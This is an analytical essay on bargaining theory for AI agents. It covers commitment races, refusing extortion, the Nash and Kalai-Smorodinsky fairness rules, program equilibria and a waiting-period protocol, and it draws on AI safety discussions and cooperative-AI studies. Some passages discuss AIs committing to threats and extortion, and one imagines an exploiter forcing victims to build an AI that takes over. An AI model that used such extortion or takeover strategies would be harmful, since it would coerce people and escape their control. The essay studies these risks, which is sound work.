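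Kokotajlo expected such defences to change everyone's incentives. Bullying is attractive to someone confident of meeting only narrow consequentialists, who give in to credible threats. If many agents have defences, a bully wastes resources on fights and may provoke the others to gang up. Defences do discourage bullying, but in our example the effect is weak unless the others gang up. If Ben can't tell who will refuse, he still gains on average by threatening strangers unless at least four in five of them refuse. If the others punished him, so that he lost 20 units each time a threat was refused, it would be enough for half to refuse.

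DiGiovanni objected that the constraint protects an agent only from exploiters who respond to it sensibly, and that some exploiters may have good reasons not to. An exploiter can reason, as the victim does, that he will lose bargaining power if he compromises whenever others hold firm, and so he should commit to not being fair. He may also avoid updating his beliefs about his victims, fearing that this would weaken his position.

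The numbers support DiGiovanni here. Suppose Ben has to choose his policy before he learns anything about Ada, and he thinks that 30% of targets yield. Threatening everyone gains him 2.5 units per target on average. If he binds himself to that policy, he will threaten Ada and lose 5 units when she refuses, while she loses 40. His policy was reasonable given what he knew when he chose it, so Ada can't assume that *r* is zero just because her rivals are rational. But this doesn't establish how large *r* is. DiGiovanni suspects that such commitments are rare, because an agent would want to make them only if it had rather extreme values and little to lose. That is reassuring about threats that would badly hurt the agent carrying them out, but Ben loses only 5 units by carrying out his, so he doesn't need extreme values to consider the commitment worth the risk.

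Kokotajlo replied that an agent can be harmed without being exploited, because exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. An agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, just as a rock can't be exploited, though other agents may still do terrible things to it. DiGiovanni agreed, but called this "kind of trivially true", since the hard part is avoiding the harm. The reply shows that the constraint can achieve its stated aim without any assumption about how rivals reason, but not that Ada should adopt it. If most of her rivals threaten regardless, she is worse off for refusing, even though none of them profits.

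By this point the two largely agreed. Kokotajlo accepted that an agent who cares only about consequences should adopt the constraint only if it expects to meet few enough rivals who will attack it anyway, which restates the condition on *r*. Kokotajlo added that an agent might also value justice for its own sake, and so might be willing to refuse even when it would lose more by refusing. Ada can't rely on that reason yet, because she is still deciding how important justice is.

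The remaining disagreement was about how far the situation favours the defender. In a commitment race, Ben has the same kind of reason to commit to threatening as Ada has to commit to refusing. Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both thought various differences might favour fair agents, but neither was confident that these were large enough to solve the problem. In our example, one important difference favours Ben, because Ada loses eight times as much as he does in a clash. DiGiovanni would rather first put safeguards in place to limit the damage from clashes, and leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AIs. Surrogate goals are one such safeguard. Oesterheld and colleagues note that surrogate goals don't harm the other player, unlike a commitment never to give in.

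Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, questioned Kokotajlo's expectation that AIs would handle these situations much better than people do. Many people give in even to empty threats, such as the threat of hell, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. Wei Dai asked why AIs that learn from humans how to handle threats, or defer to humans about them, wouldn't be about as bad at it. Kokotajlo conceded the point for AIs that defer, but thought that AIs that learn from humans could in principle surpass them.

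Kokotajlo also argued that poor individual judgement needn't be disastrous. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. In the calculation, *q* can be close to 1 without attracting threats if someone else makes threatening unprofitable. This depends on an enforcer stronger than the extorters, which Ada may not have. Wei Dai added that exploitation could become much worse than it is today. Exploiters today need their victims alive to work and have to worry about rebellion, but a future one could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and let that AI take over.

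Wei Dai's examples show that people often yield. They don't show how often, or that people who thought about it in advance would choose the same policy. But the point about deference applies to a society that spends a century debating its values while an AI bargains for it. If the AI asks the public what to do each time a threat arrives, Ben only needs to predict how a frightened public will respond. However capable the AI is, he will go on threatening it if he expects the public to give in more than a fifth of the time. The society could avoid this by deciding on a policy of refusal before any threat arrives and instructing the AI not to ask again.

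## Can an undecided agent commit to a fair split?

An agent who refuses extortion still has to decide how much to accept when nobody is threatening her. She could bind herself to a fairness rule, which picks one division from all the possible ones. But the best-known fairness rules can pick different divisions even when both sides' values are known.

### Two formulas for fairness

Nash published his formula in 1950, and Kalai and Smorodinsky followed with its main competitor in 1975. Ada's gain over the disagreement outcome is *a*, and Ben's is *b*.

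- The Nash solution picks the division that makes *a* × *b* as large as possible.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution first works out the most that each side could gain if the other got only its disagreement outcome. Call these amounts *A* and *B*. It then picks the best division at which *a*/*A* = *b*/*B*. As *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) explains, the aim is to equalize the two sides' proportional benefits.

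Suppose Ada values every unit equally, and so does Ben. Each has a disagreement outcome of 10 units, so the most either can gain is 80, by taking 90 and leaving the other with 10. An equal split gives each a gain of 40, half of that maximum, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ada 50 units. The Nash solution also gives her 50, because the product of their gains is 40 × 40 = 1,600, and any other division makes it smaller.

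Now suppose Ada concludes that any units beyond 40 would be worthless to her. The Nash solution gives her 40 and Ben 60, so the product of their gains is 30 × 50 = 1,500. Giving her less would reduce this product, and giving her more would take units from Ben without benefiting her. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, she gets less because her wants are modest. She can gain at most 30, while Ben can still gain 80, so she gets about 31.8 units and he gets about 68.2, which gives each of them about 73% of their maximum possible gain.

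| What Ada comes to value | Her share under Nash | Her share under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally | 50 | 50 |
| Only the first 60 units | 50 | 40.8 |
| Only the first 40 units | 40 | 31.8 |
| Units beyond the 40th at half the value of earlier ones | 40 | 43.7 |

The two rules give different results in the row for 60 units. Nash assumed that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the outcome. Under his rule, Ada was only going to get 50 units, so it doesn't matter that she has no use for more than 60. Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped Nash's assumption, partly because it allows a bargainer to end up with less after her own options improve.

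The bottom row is closest to Ada's present position. If she thinks she is equally likely to value every unit or only the first 40, she might count each unit beyond the 40th at half value. This assumes that she can measure her possible future values on a common scale, which philosophers dispute. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives her more than the other rule, so she can't tell which rule favours her until she knows more about her values.

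Neither rule requires Ada to compare her values with Ben's, and multiplying all of hers by ten wouldn't change either rule's answer. But her fair share in these examples can range from 31.8 to 50 units, depending on how her own gains compare with each other. If she commits to 31.8 and later finds she values every unit, she will have given up 18.2 units unnecessarily. If she commits to 50 and later finds she needs only 40, she will have 10 more than she needs. Ada therefore has a reason to assume she will want a lot, while Ben has a reason to assume she won't.

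### When two fair-minded agents clash

Suppose both sides know that Ada wants only 40 units. She follows Nash and demands 40. Ben follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and demands 68.2. Their demands add up to 108.2, so bargaining fails and each gets 10, although each asked only for the share a respectable theory of fairness assigns them. If they swapped rules, she would demand 31.8 and he would demand 60, leaving 8.2 units unclaimed. Their demands clash when each adopts the rule that favours them, which we should expect if people choose their principles based partly on the result.

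The two AIs that go to war over bullying in Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* are in this position. One judges bullying by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In our example, Ada and Ben each demand 8.2 units too much by the other's standard.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem with trained AI agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They use "normative disagreement" to mean disagreement over which principle should select among outcomes that benefit everyone. Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose B or S and get nothing unless they match. If both choose B, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. Someone who wants to maximize the total payoff favours B, and someone who wants to maximize the worse-off player's payoff favours S. Tossing a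 coin to decide whether both play B or both play S gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximizes the Nash product.

This problem arises only when the situation is asymmetric. If the two players' positions are mirror images, every impartial principle leads to the same choice, provided the players can toss a shared coin. This is why Ada got 50 under both formulas when she and Ben each valued every unit equally.

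Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat, learning to cooperate according to a particular idea of the common good and to punish partners who cheated. Agents who had never met usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to do so, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In lopsided bargaining games, they did slightly worse with strangers who shared their idea of the common good and much worse with strangers who had a different one.

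One of these games used a grid with two kinds of coins. The players had to work together to collect one kind, which produced the largest total but benefited one player more. The disadvantaged player could collect the other kind alone. An agent who cared about inequality would let the disadvantaged player do this now and then, but some agents treated it as cheating and punished it, because they could not tell a partner with a different idea of fairness from one with none.

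Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable principles. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following a different principle, it drew again from its list before considering punishment. Coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. Ada could use a list like this, since she has no settled view of fairness to defend. If she accepts both formulas and Ben accepts only Kalai-Smorodinsky, she gets 31.8 units instead of the 10 she would get from a clash. But if Ben knows what is on her list, he has an incentive to remove the Nash solution from his own. Stastny and colleagues found the same general tradeoff, in which flexible agents cooperate with more partners but rigid partners can exploit them.

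They also assumed that every agent knew exactly how much its partner valued each outcome. Ada can't supply that information even about herself, so her partner might mistake her uncertainty for cheating or for a different principle.

People may not share Nash's view of fairness either. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites experiments by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello in which people preferred something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If Ben represents people like these, a strict commitment to Nash is likely to cause Ada trouble whenever her wants are modest.

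### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

Ada could reduce the damage from these clashes by randomly accepting some unfair offers and rejecting others. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky describes how this would work in a standard experiment. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

If the responder rejects everything below $5, she gets nothing from a proposer who believes that $4.99 is fair. If she accepts everything, a proposer who knows this will offer her almost nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that she always accept $5 or more, and accept lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer can't profit from making them. For example, she would accept $4 about 83% of the time. The proposer keeps $6 when she accepts, so on average he gets slightly less than the $5 he would get from an equal split.

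Ada's calculation has to include the 10 units each side gets if bargaining fails. Suppose she considers 50 fair and Ben offers her 30. He gets 70 if she accepts and 10 if she doesn't. If she accepts with probability just under two thirds, he expects just under 50, so he would do better offering the equal split. Ada expects about 23, compared with 30 if she took the offer. In general, she accepts an offer of *x* units with probability just under 40/(90 − *x*), which is Ben's gain from a fair split divided by his gain from the split he proposes, both measured from the 10 units he gets if bargaining fails.

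Small disagreements about fairness now do much less damage. An offer of 45 would be worth about 41 units to Ada on average, whereas a rigid demand for 50 would leave her with 10. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives this as a reason not to retaliate too harshly, since a slightly unfair offer could be an honest mistake. The rule also helps when the two formulas conflict. If Ada considers 40 fair and Ben offers 31.8, she can accept about 86% of the time without letting him gain from the low offer. They would still fail to agree about one time in seven, but Kokotajlo's two AIs were certain to fight.

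The same rule helps her in a commitment race. She expects about 23 units if Ben has already locked in 70, and 50 if he hasn't. Following the rule is better than waiting if the chance that he has locked in is below three quarters, while a rigid commitment to 50 was better only if that chance was below one half. If the chance is one in four, she averages about 43 units with the rule and 40 with the rigid commitment.

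But random rejection improves Ben's position too. If Ada is rigidly committed to 50 and he demands 70, he gets only 10. If she uses random rejection, he gets nearly 50 on average, so he risks almost nothing by demanding 70 in the hope that she has no rule. Suppose he can't tell Ada apart from other bargainers, and one in four of them accepts anything. To make his demand unprofitable, she could accept his offer of 30 at most about 56% of the time, which would leave her with 21 units on average. Yudkowsky makes the same point about "dove" agents who accept poor offers, arguing that the more of them there are, the more severe everyone else has to be.

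This might explain why people reject low offers more often than they would if they followed the formula. In one set of results Yudkowsky reports, people accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer could therefore expect only $3.15 from offering $3, compared with $4.80 from offering $5. People are much more willing to accept $2 if they know the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more. They seem to be responding to the proposer's choice as well as the amount, as someone trying to discourage unfair offers would. But the evidence doesn't show that they follow anything like Yudkowsky's rule, and an automatic dislike of being cheated would produce similar figures.

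Yudkowsky suggests the rule informally and hasn't derived it from a theory of rational choice. The rule is deliberately wasteful, because some unfair offers have to fail. Yudkowsky proposed it after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can avoid all waste and also give the parties no reason to lie about their preferences. The rule is meant to waste as little as possible while ensuring that nobody gains by exaggerating what they deserve.

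### Rivals who have already committed to more

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that we can't rely on what DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy to prevent conflict. Under this policy, an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. Even if everyone agreed on what is fair, the policy would end conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopted it, or if the others adjusted their demands to those who did.

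DiGiovanni doubts that nearly all agents would come to adopt it by reasoning alike and each realising that the others would reach the same conclusion. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently, or notice different evidence about each other. Experience won't necessarily make them bargain alike either, because the most effective way to bargain depends on whom you have bargained with. An agent who has mostly met pushovers will learn different habits from one who has mostly met people like Ada.

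Ben may not adjust to Ada, because he may have fixed his demand without looking at her rule, just as she fixed her rule without looking at his demand. DiGiovanni raised the same objection to Kokotajlo's constraint, but doesn't expect most agents to make aggressive demands, since a wider range of partners would accept fair ones.

A commenter called interstice replied that fairness can benefit agents even if they don't reason alike. Ben might read Ada's code and see that she will refuse a high demand, or he might have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important, but pointed out that Ada could also read Ben's code, see that he had committed to demanding 70, and give in. And if she thinks some agents have committed to high demands, insisting on fairness with everyone is risky.

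interstice also argued that agents who bind themselves to policies that look good in advance will end up with more resources, so competition should favour them. DiGiovanni answered that competition rewards only those commitments that others learn of in time to respond.

DiGiovanni's argument succeeds against the claim that fair-minded agents would always avoid disaster, but it doesn't show that Ada would do better without a fairness rule. In our example, random rejection is better for her than waiting unless there is more than a 75% chance that Ben has already locked in 70, and the exchange gives no evidence that such rivals are that common. This threshold depends heavily on how bad disagreement is. If disagreement left each side 100 units in debt instead of giving them 10, Ada could accept an offer of 30 about 88% of the time without letting Ben profit, but her losses in the other 12% of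 cases would reduce her average to only about 15 units. Random rejection would then beat waiting only if the chance that he had locked in was below about 57%.

interstice finally asked why people couldn't leave these problems to future AIs. Besides the worry that early AIs may commit before they are wise, DiGiovanni replied that people may already have built bad decisions into them, for example by training an AI to follow the Fair Policy with no other safeguards. For the society that is still debating its values, this suggests treating a fairness rule as one protection among several.

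### Fairness rules that reward threats less

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both take the disagreement outcome as given, even if a threat produced it. Suppose Ben arranges to destroy 40 of Ada's other units if they fail to agree, and loses nothing by doing so. Her disagreement outcome falls from 10 to −30. If she values every unit equally, the Nash solution now gives her 30 units and Ben 70. Ada can't both follow this rule and refuse extortion, because the rule requires her to concede units in response to a threat.

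The same thing happens in the standard solution for two players who can pay each other. According to *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, if you gain the power to do something that you don't care about and your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not doing it. Its pseudonymous author, Diffractor, traces the problem to an assumption that having more options should never leave a player with less. This assumption fails in the game of Chicken, where any sensible opponent will swerve if your car has never had a steering wheel, but can demand that you swerve some of the time once you have one.

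Diffractor's first remedy is to change where bargaining starts. Each side's plan for what to do if talks fail must be its best response to the other's plan. If destroying Ada's units brings Ben nothing once talks have failed, his threat to do so no longer counts, and the two sides split the surplus from a less hostile starting point. But many pairs of plans usually meet this condition, and Diffractor found no principled way to choose among them.

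One reader argued that a player might sincerely choose to drive straight ahead if bargaining failed, so it isn't obvious that the hostile plans are unrealistic. The reader also noted that agents would have another reason to change their preferences before bargaining, to secure a better starting point. This matters for Ada because she is still forming her preferences and might drift towards values that make her fallback plan more intimidating.

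A later proposal by Diffractor, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, makes the disagreement outcome much less important. In our example, it averages two cases. In the first, Ada takes as much as she can without making Ben prefer to walk away, and in the second, Ben does the same to Ada. If both value every unit equally, Ada gets 90 in the first case and 10 in the second, for an average of 50.

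Ben's threat to destroy 40 units has a limited effect on this average. Ada would now accept none of the 100 units rather than let talks fail, so she gets the average of 90 and 0, which is 45. A worse threat wouldn't lower her share further as long as they are dividing only the 100 units, because Ben can't take more than 100. Under the Nash solution, a threat to destroy 100 of her units would leave her with nothing.

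Some threats still work under the ROSE value. A player can gain by threatening to spoil only the choices he dislikes among those the other player could make, although what he wins depends on how much he benefits from getting his way, not on how much damage he could do. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions. And if Ada wants only 40 units, the ROSE value gives her 25, less than either of the older formulas would. Ada might reasonably adopt it for protection against threats, but that would add one more idea of fairness that could clash with Ben's. DiGiovanni is more interested in why an agent might refuse all such formulas than in finding better ones.

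### Bargaining over which rule to use

Two agents who accept that they should be fair, but disagree about how, could bargain over the rule itself. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) analyses a procedure for this. Each player names a fairness rule and demands what it recommends. If the demands clash, the players rule out every outcome that gives either player more than that player just demanded. They then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeat.

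Suppose Ada wants only 40 units and names the Nash rule, while Ben names Kalai-Smorodinsky. They first demand 40 and 68.2. Ben can now hope for at most 68.2, and because his rule depends on that maximum, it entitles him to only 62.8 in the next round. His demand then drops to 61.0 and keeps falling towards 60. Ada's demand stays at 40 because removing options the Nash solution wouldn't select doesn't change it. Ben ends up with the Nash division although he never accepted the Nash rule.

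van Damme proved that Nash is the only rule that both players can name, in every bargaining problem, without either having a reason to switch. The proof restricts the players to rules that waste nothing, treat them symmetrically, ignore the scale on which they measure their values, and respond in a particular way to their attitudes to risk. Ben therefore can't name "everything for Ben" as his rule. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, used a different procedure that allows the players to name any bargaining solution and works for any number of them. It also supports Nash.

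These results depend on the bargaining procedure, so they may not give Ada a reason to commit to Nash before she knows her values. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) designed a procedure in which players can revise their claims or make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. It leads to the Nash solution if the players can't revise their claims at all, and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can make every revision they want. If Ben understands this, he will argue about the procedure for the same reason he argued about the formula.

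Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, showed that van Damme's procedure can leave value unclaimed when the players name different rules, and offered a modified version that leads to the same conclusions. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, proposed a procedure that improves the disagreement outcome at each step until the players approach a division that wastes nothing. A society could write a procedure like this into its AI's instructions without choosing between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules.

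The society would still have to persuade its rivals to take part. A rival that has already locked in 70 units has no reason to enter a procedure that could give it less, unless it expects the society to refuse its demand. The procedures also require information about how much each side values the possible outcomes when bargaining begins. If a rival arrives ten years into the century of debate, the society's AI will have to use provisional values or ask for a number of units that doesn't depend on the society's values.

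## Can offers be made conditional on what rivals commit to?

A fairness rule is based on a view of what each side deserves. Ada could instead make a conditional commitment, which depends on what Ben has committed to. The simplest version is "I will cooperate if and only if you are bound to this same rule."

### Cooperating with anyone who adopts the same rule

Suppose Ada and Ben each have a fleet of warships and must decide, once and at the same time, whether to scrap it.

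| | Ben scraps his fleet | Ben keeps his fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Ada scraps her fleet | 40 units each | Ada 0, Ben 60 |
| Ada keeps her fleet | Ada 60, Ben 0 | 20 units each |

Whatever Ben does, Ada gets 20 units more by keeping her fleet, and the same is true for him. So they both keep their fleets and get 20 units each, though they would get 40 each if both scrapped them. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which scrapping the fleet is cooperating and keeping it is defecting.

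In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose Ada and Ben both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 40 units. If Ben submits anything else, Ada's program defects and he gets at most 20. Neither player can gain by switching programs, and Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs with this property a program equilibrium.

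The same idea works in other games. Each program checks whether all the others have the same text. If they do, it plays its part in an agreed plan, and if a single player's program differs, it punishes that player. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

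In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a more general result than Tennenholtz's for two players. It also covers plans that depend on a shared lottery, such as tossing a coin to decide who gets the larger prize. In one of their games, two players treated alike can get 5 each with a shared lottery, but at most 3.125 each under Tennenholtz's result. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without committing.

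Conditional commitments can be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to do whatever the other does, mutual cooperation satisfies both promises, but so does mutual defection. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each commitment depend on the other commitment rather than on the action it leads to. For example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer known to cooperate with lawyers of the same type and to be aggressive with all others. Hiring the lawyer is the commitment, and the lawyers only have to recognise each other's type.

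Both theorems assume that each commitment can respond to exactly what the other side has committed to. Tennenholtz's program also requires identical text, so it would defect against a program that did the same thing but was written differently. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls such equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run the other program to see what it does. Partial information may still help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that programs could sustain more cooperation when they had more information about each other.

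Programs can also be written in ordinary English. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, ran a tournament between nine strategies written this way. In each round, one strategy controlled some money and could either split it equally with another or keep it all. A language model read both texts and decided which choice the first strategy implied. The highest scorer shared only with strategies that would share with it. The two that ignored their opponents, by always sharing or always taking, came last. The other seven all responded to their opponents in some way, so the field favoured conditional sharers. Receiving a share was also worth about five times what the giver gave up. Players could only split equally or take everything, so they couldn't disagree about the size of a fair share.

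### What matching asks of an undecided agent

To adopt the rule about fleets, Ada has to know that she prefers both sides scrapping their fleets to both keeping them, and both keeping them to scrapping hers alone. Unlike Nash's formula, the rule doesn't require her to know how much better one outcome is than another. She also doesn't need to decide how she would feel about keeping her fleet after Ben had scrapped his, unless she expects him to scrap it unconditionally.

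Ada needs a measure of comparable effort if the two sides can reduce their fleets by different amounts. Suppose she has 50 ships and Ben has 100. If each scraps ten, she gives up 20% of her fleet and he gives up 10% of his. If each scraps 20%, she loses ten ships and he loses 20. Ben will prefer to match ship for ship, and Ada will prefer percentages. But she can choose a measure without deciding what she would do with the resources she saves. Both sides can also count ships more easily than they can check a report about someone's values.

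The number of ships scrapped can still be a poor measure of sacrifice. If Ada later decides that exploring distant space matters most, and her warships could have been used for it, scrapping ten may turn out to be a much larger sacrifice for her than for Ben. She can limit this risk by matching in small steps or by excluding assets she might later consider irreplaceable.

### Why matching does not settle a division

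Ada could try the same approach when she and Ben divide 100 units, with the rule "I demand 50 if you are bound to this same rule." The difficulty is deciding what she should do if he isn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she loses nothing by punishing Ben for defecting, because defecting is also her best reply. But when he demands 70 of the 100 units, she loses 20 units if she punishes him by insisting on 50.

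The theorems also don't determine which share Ada should ask for. Each side gets 10 units if bargaining fails, so conditional commitments can sustain any division that gives both of them at least that much, from 90 for Ben and 10 for Ada to the reverse. Kalai and colleagues recognise the problem and compare it to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office with a pile of possible contracts, where a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They think the two could probably coordinate by talking first, but talking may not help if Ben insists on one contract and Ada on another.

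A program equilibrium is also a pair of programs that are best replies to each other, and the theorems don't show that bargainers would arrive at one. DiGiovanni doubts that even advanced AIs would, since an agent may get a worse deal by learning enough about its counterpart to choose a best reply. *Taboo "equilibrium"* considers three ways two bargainers might try to guarantee compatible demands.

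Ada could consult the register of Ben's commitments before making her own, but he may have written his program to demand more from anyone who looks. Suppose it demands 80 units from people who looked and 50 from everyone else. If Ada looks, she can get only 20 units. If she commits to 50 without looking, she gets 50 when his demand is compatible with hers and 10 when it isn't. She should expect to get more by not looking if she thinks the chance of compatibility is above one in four.

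Ben could watch the register, wait until she has read it, and then lock in a high demand, so he doesn't need a program that can tell whether she looked. If he could detect people's intentions directly, he could raise his demand only for those who meant to adapt, and not for those who were just curious.

Ada could choose her program without seeing Ben's and include a clause that lowers her demand if it is incompatible with his. Her program might demand 50 at first, then accept whatever his leaves her. Ben can respond with a program that demands 89 from any program with such a clause and 50 from the rest. Ada would then get 11 units, barely more than if bargaining had failed. If she adds a minimum of 30, Ben can demand 70, so her minimum is in effect her demand.

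She may therefore prefer a program that never backs down. If Ben reasons the same way, they can end up with rigid programs that make incompatible demands, even though both could have written flexible programs. Random rejection would protect her from being exploited in this way, but some deals would fail. DiGiovanni notes that renegotiation programs also avoid the problem, because they adjust only for a counterpart that hasn't raised its demands in response.

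Ada might hope that Ben reasons as she does. If he does, her decision to demand 50 would be strong evidence that he will demand 50 too, even if neither can see the other's program. But agents who share a decision theory can still apply it differently. DiGiovanni expects rational agents to fall into several groups, where an agent can accurately predict others from its own reasoning only if they are in the same group.

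This option is especially doubtful for Ada because she is undecided and her rival, Ben, is settled. She might reason that two parties who can't compare their claims should split equally, while Ben reasons that someone with no settled use for the resource will accept less. Both could reach these conclusions without a mistake in logic. Two undecided societies, or two copies of the same AI in matching positions, are more likely to reason alike.

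DiGiovanni's argument shows that conditional commitments don't guarantee agreement, but not that clashes are inevitable or how common they would be. Exploiting Ada's flexibility is also risky for Ben. If he writes a program that demands 80 from people who look, and she has locked in 50 after looking, they both get 10. The demand therefore makes sense only if he is fairly confident that someone who looks will give in.

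### A waiting period before commitments bind

One proposed fix, a protocol called Boomerang, gives both sides a last chance to withdraw. They publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain or a register run by an international body. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period.

Suppose the waiting period is one hour. Ben publishes a demand for 70 units at noon. Ada hasn't seen it and publishes a demand for 50 a minute later. Without the waiting period, they would clash. Under the protocol, before their own hour is up, each sends the system a sealed decision to keep or withdraw their demand. Only the person whose hour ends later, in this case Ada, can make this decision depend on the other's. She can write, "If Ben keeps his demand, I withdraw mine." Ben keeps his, so she withdraws and takes the remaining 30.

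The decisions have to stay secret until the waiting period ends. Otherwise, Ben could immediately announce that he would never withdraw, and the race to commit would become a race to make this announcement. Anyone who learns a sealed decision can therefore cancel the commitment, which discourages early announcements. If Ben tells Ada that he has decided to keep his demand for 70, she can cancel his commitment to it.

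Another rule allows bargaining during the delay. If Ada discovers that Ben would rather have 65 units close to home than 70 scattered ones, she can offer him the 65, and he can make his withdrawal conditional on her keeping the offer. They can then replace a hasty division with one they both prefer.

The protocol saves Ada from the worst outcome but doesn't make the division fair. If the later party always withdraws, she gets 50 units when she publishes first and 30 when Ben does. With an even chance of being first, she averages 40. She still has a reason to publish a demand before she has settled her values, because she gets 20 fewer units if she publishes even a minute after Ben.

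Ben might also refuse to withdraw when he comes second, hoping to frighten Ada into withdrawing or to make others fear him in future. He could weaken the secrecy rule by telling Ada his decision and paying a reliable agent to seal and submit it for him. The biggest difficulty is persuading people to use the protocol. If Ben can make an equally believable commitment somewhere else, he can avoid the waiting period. The protocol would work best if the most important parties joined before any of them knew who would benefit from ruthless commitments.

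### When concessions become precedents

If Ada and Ben will bargain repeatedly, Ada may have less to fear from a clash and more to fear from giving in. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, modelled two players who divide a good every period, which in our example means 100 units each year. Each player can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand of at least half. If only one commits, that player gets what they demanded and the other gets the rest. If they commit to incompatible demands, they lose that year's units. If both stay flexible, they keep the status quo, which is the division from the last year in which they didn't clash.

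Pei first considered a version in which the players' choices don't affect the status quo. In the equilibria Pei studied, players who commit always demand everything. A moderate demand has no lasting benefit, and a player does better by sometimes demanding everything and sometimes staying flexible.

The result changes when each division becomes the precedent for the next. Pei proved that if the players are patient and the cost of committing is low, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every year. They rarely stay flexible to save that cost, because the other player occasionally demands everything. If that demand succeeds, the flexible player gets nothing that year and can expect nothing afterwards. These equilibria exist for any starting division that gives each player something.

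The players respond to the record of past divisions, so neither has to read the other's program. The model gives Ada a reason to insist on half from the beginning, even if she has no immediate use for the units. If she gives way while she is deciding what she values, she may have to bargain from that concession once she has decided. This behaviour is provably stable if both players expect it, but they still have to come to expect it. The result also depends on many later rounds, so it helps Ada little if she and Ben will divide distant space only once.

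### Agents that learn to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler arrangement in which AI agents didn't need to see how the others made decisions. At each step, every agent proposed an action for itself, then saw all the proposals and decided whether to commit to them. The environment enforced the proposed actions if every agent committed; otherwise, each agent could act as it liked.

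The agents learned by trial and error to maximise their own rewards. Their training method let them estimate how a proposal would affect whether the others would commit. In some versions, Zhu and colleagues penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent lost 1 point if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, it lost nothing and the other lost 3. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, but to defect whenever they had no agreement. Once trained, they refused to commit to cooperating when a partner proposed defection. Agents trained separately without the commitment stage learned to defect, as did agents that could offer each other payments.

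Another game was closer to a division problem. If one agent took the aggressive action and the other gave way, the first gained 2 points and the second lost 1. If both took the same action, neither gained or lost points. No agreement about a single step could benefit both. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns, so each gained 1 point every two steps. In another test, agents in groups of up to ten could contribute to a shared fund or rely on others' contributions. They accepted more than 99% of the joint proposals in the version with the penalty.

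These results support the idea that self-interested agents can learn to use conditional commitments without reading each other's code, but we can't infer much from them about a dispute between Ada and Ben over 50 or 70 units. The players in these games had matching positions, so there was an obvious fair plan. They also trained together, which gave them many chances to recover from failed agreements, and the environment made their promises binding. Their rewards were fixed throughout, whereas Ada would have to judge proposals by whatever she could already say about her values.

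### Matching offers in practice

In 2007, the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2020. It offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU could make this offer without ranking every possible climate agreement, but applying it required judging which cuts were comparable. Choosing 1990 as the baseline favoured countries whose emissions had fallen soon afterwards. The EU never raised its 2020 target to 30%.

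The unconditional 20% was still useful because, if every country had promised only to match the others, they could all have kept their promises by doing nothing. Combining an unconditional minimum with a further conditional offer avoids this, although committing to the minimum gives up some leverage.

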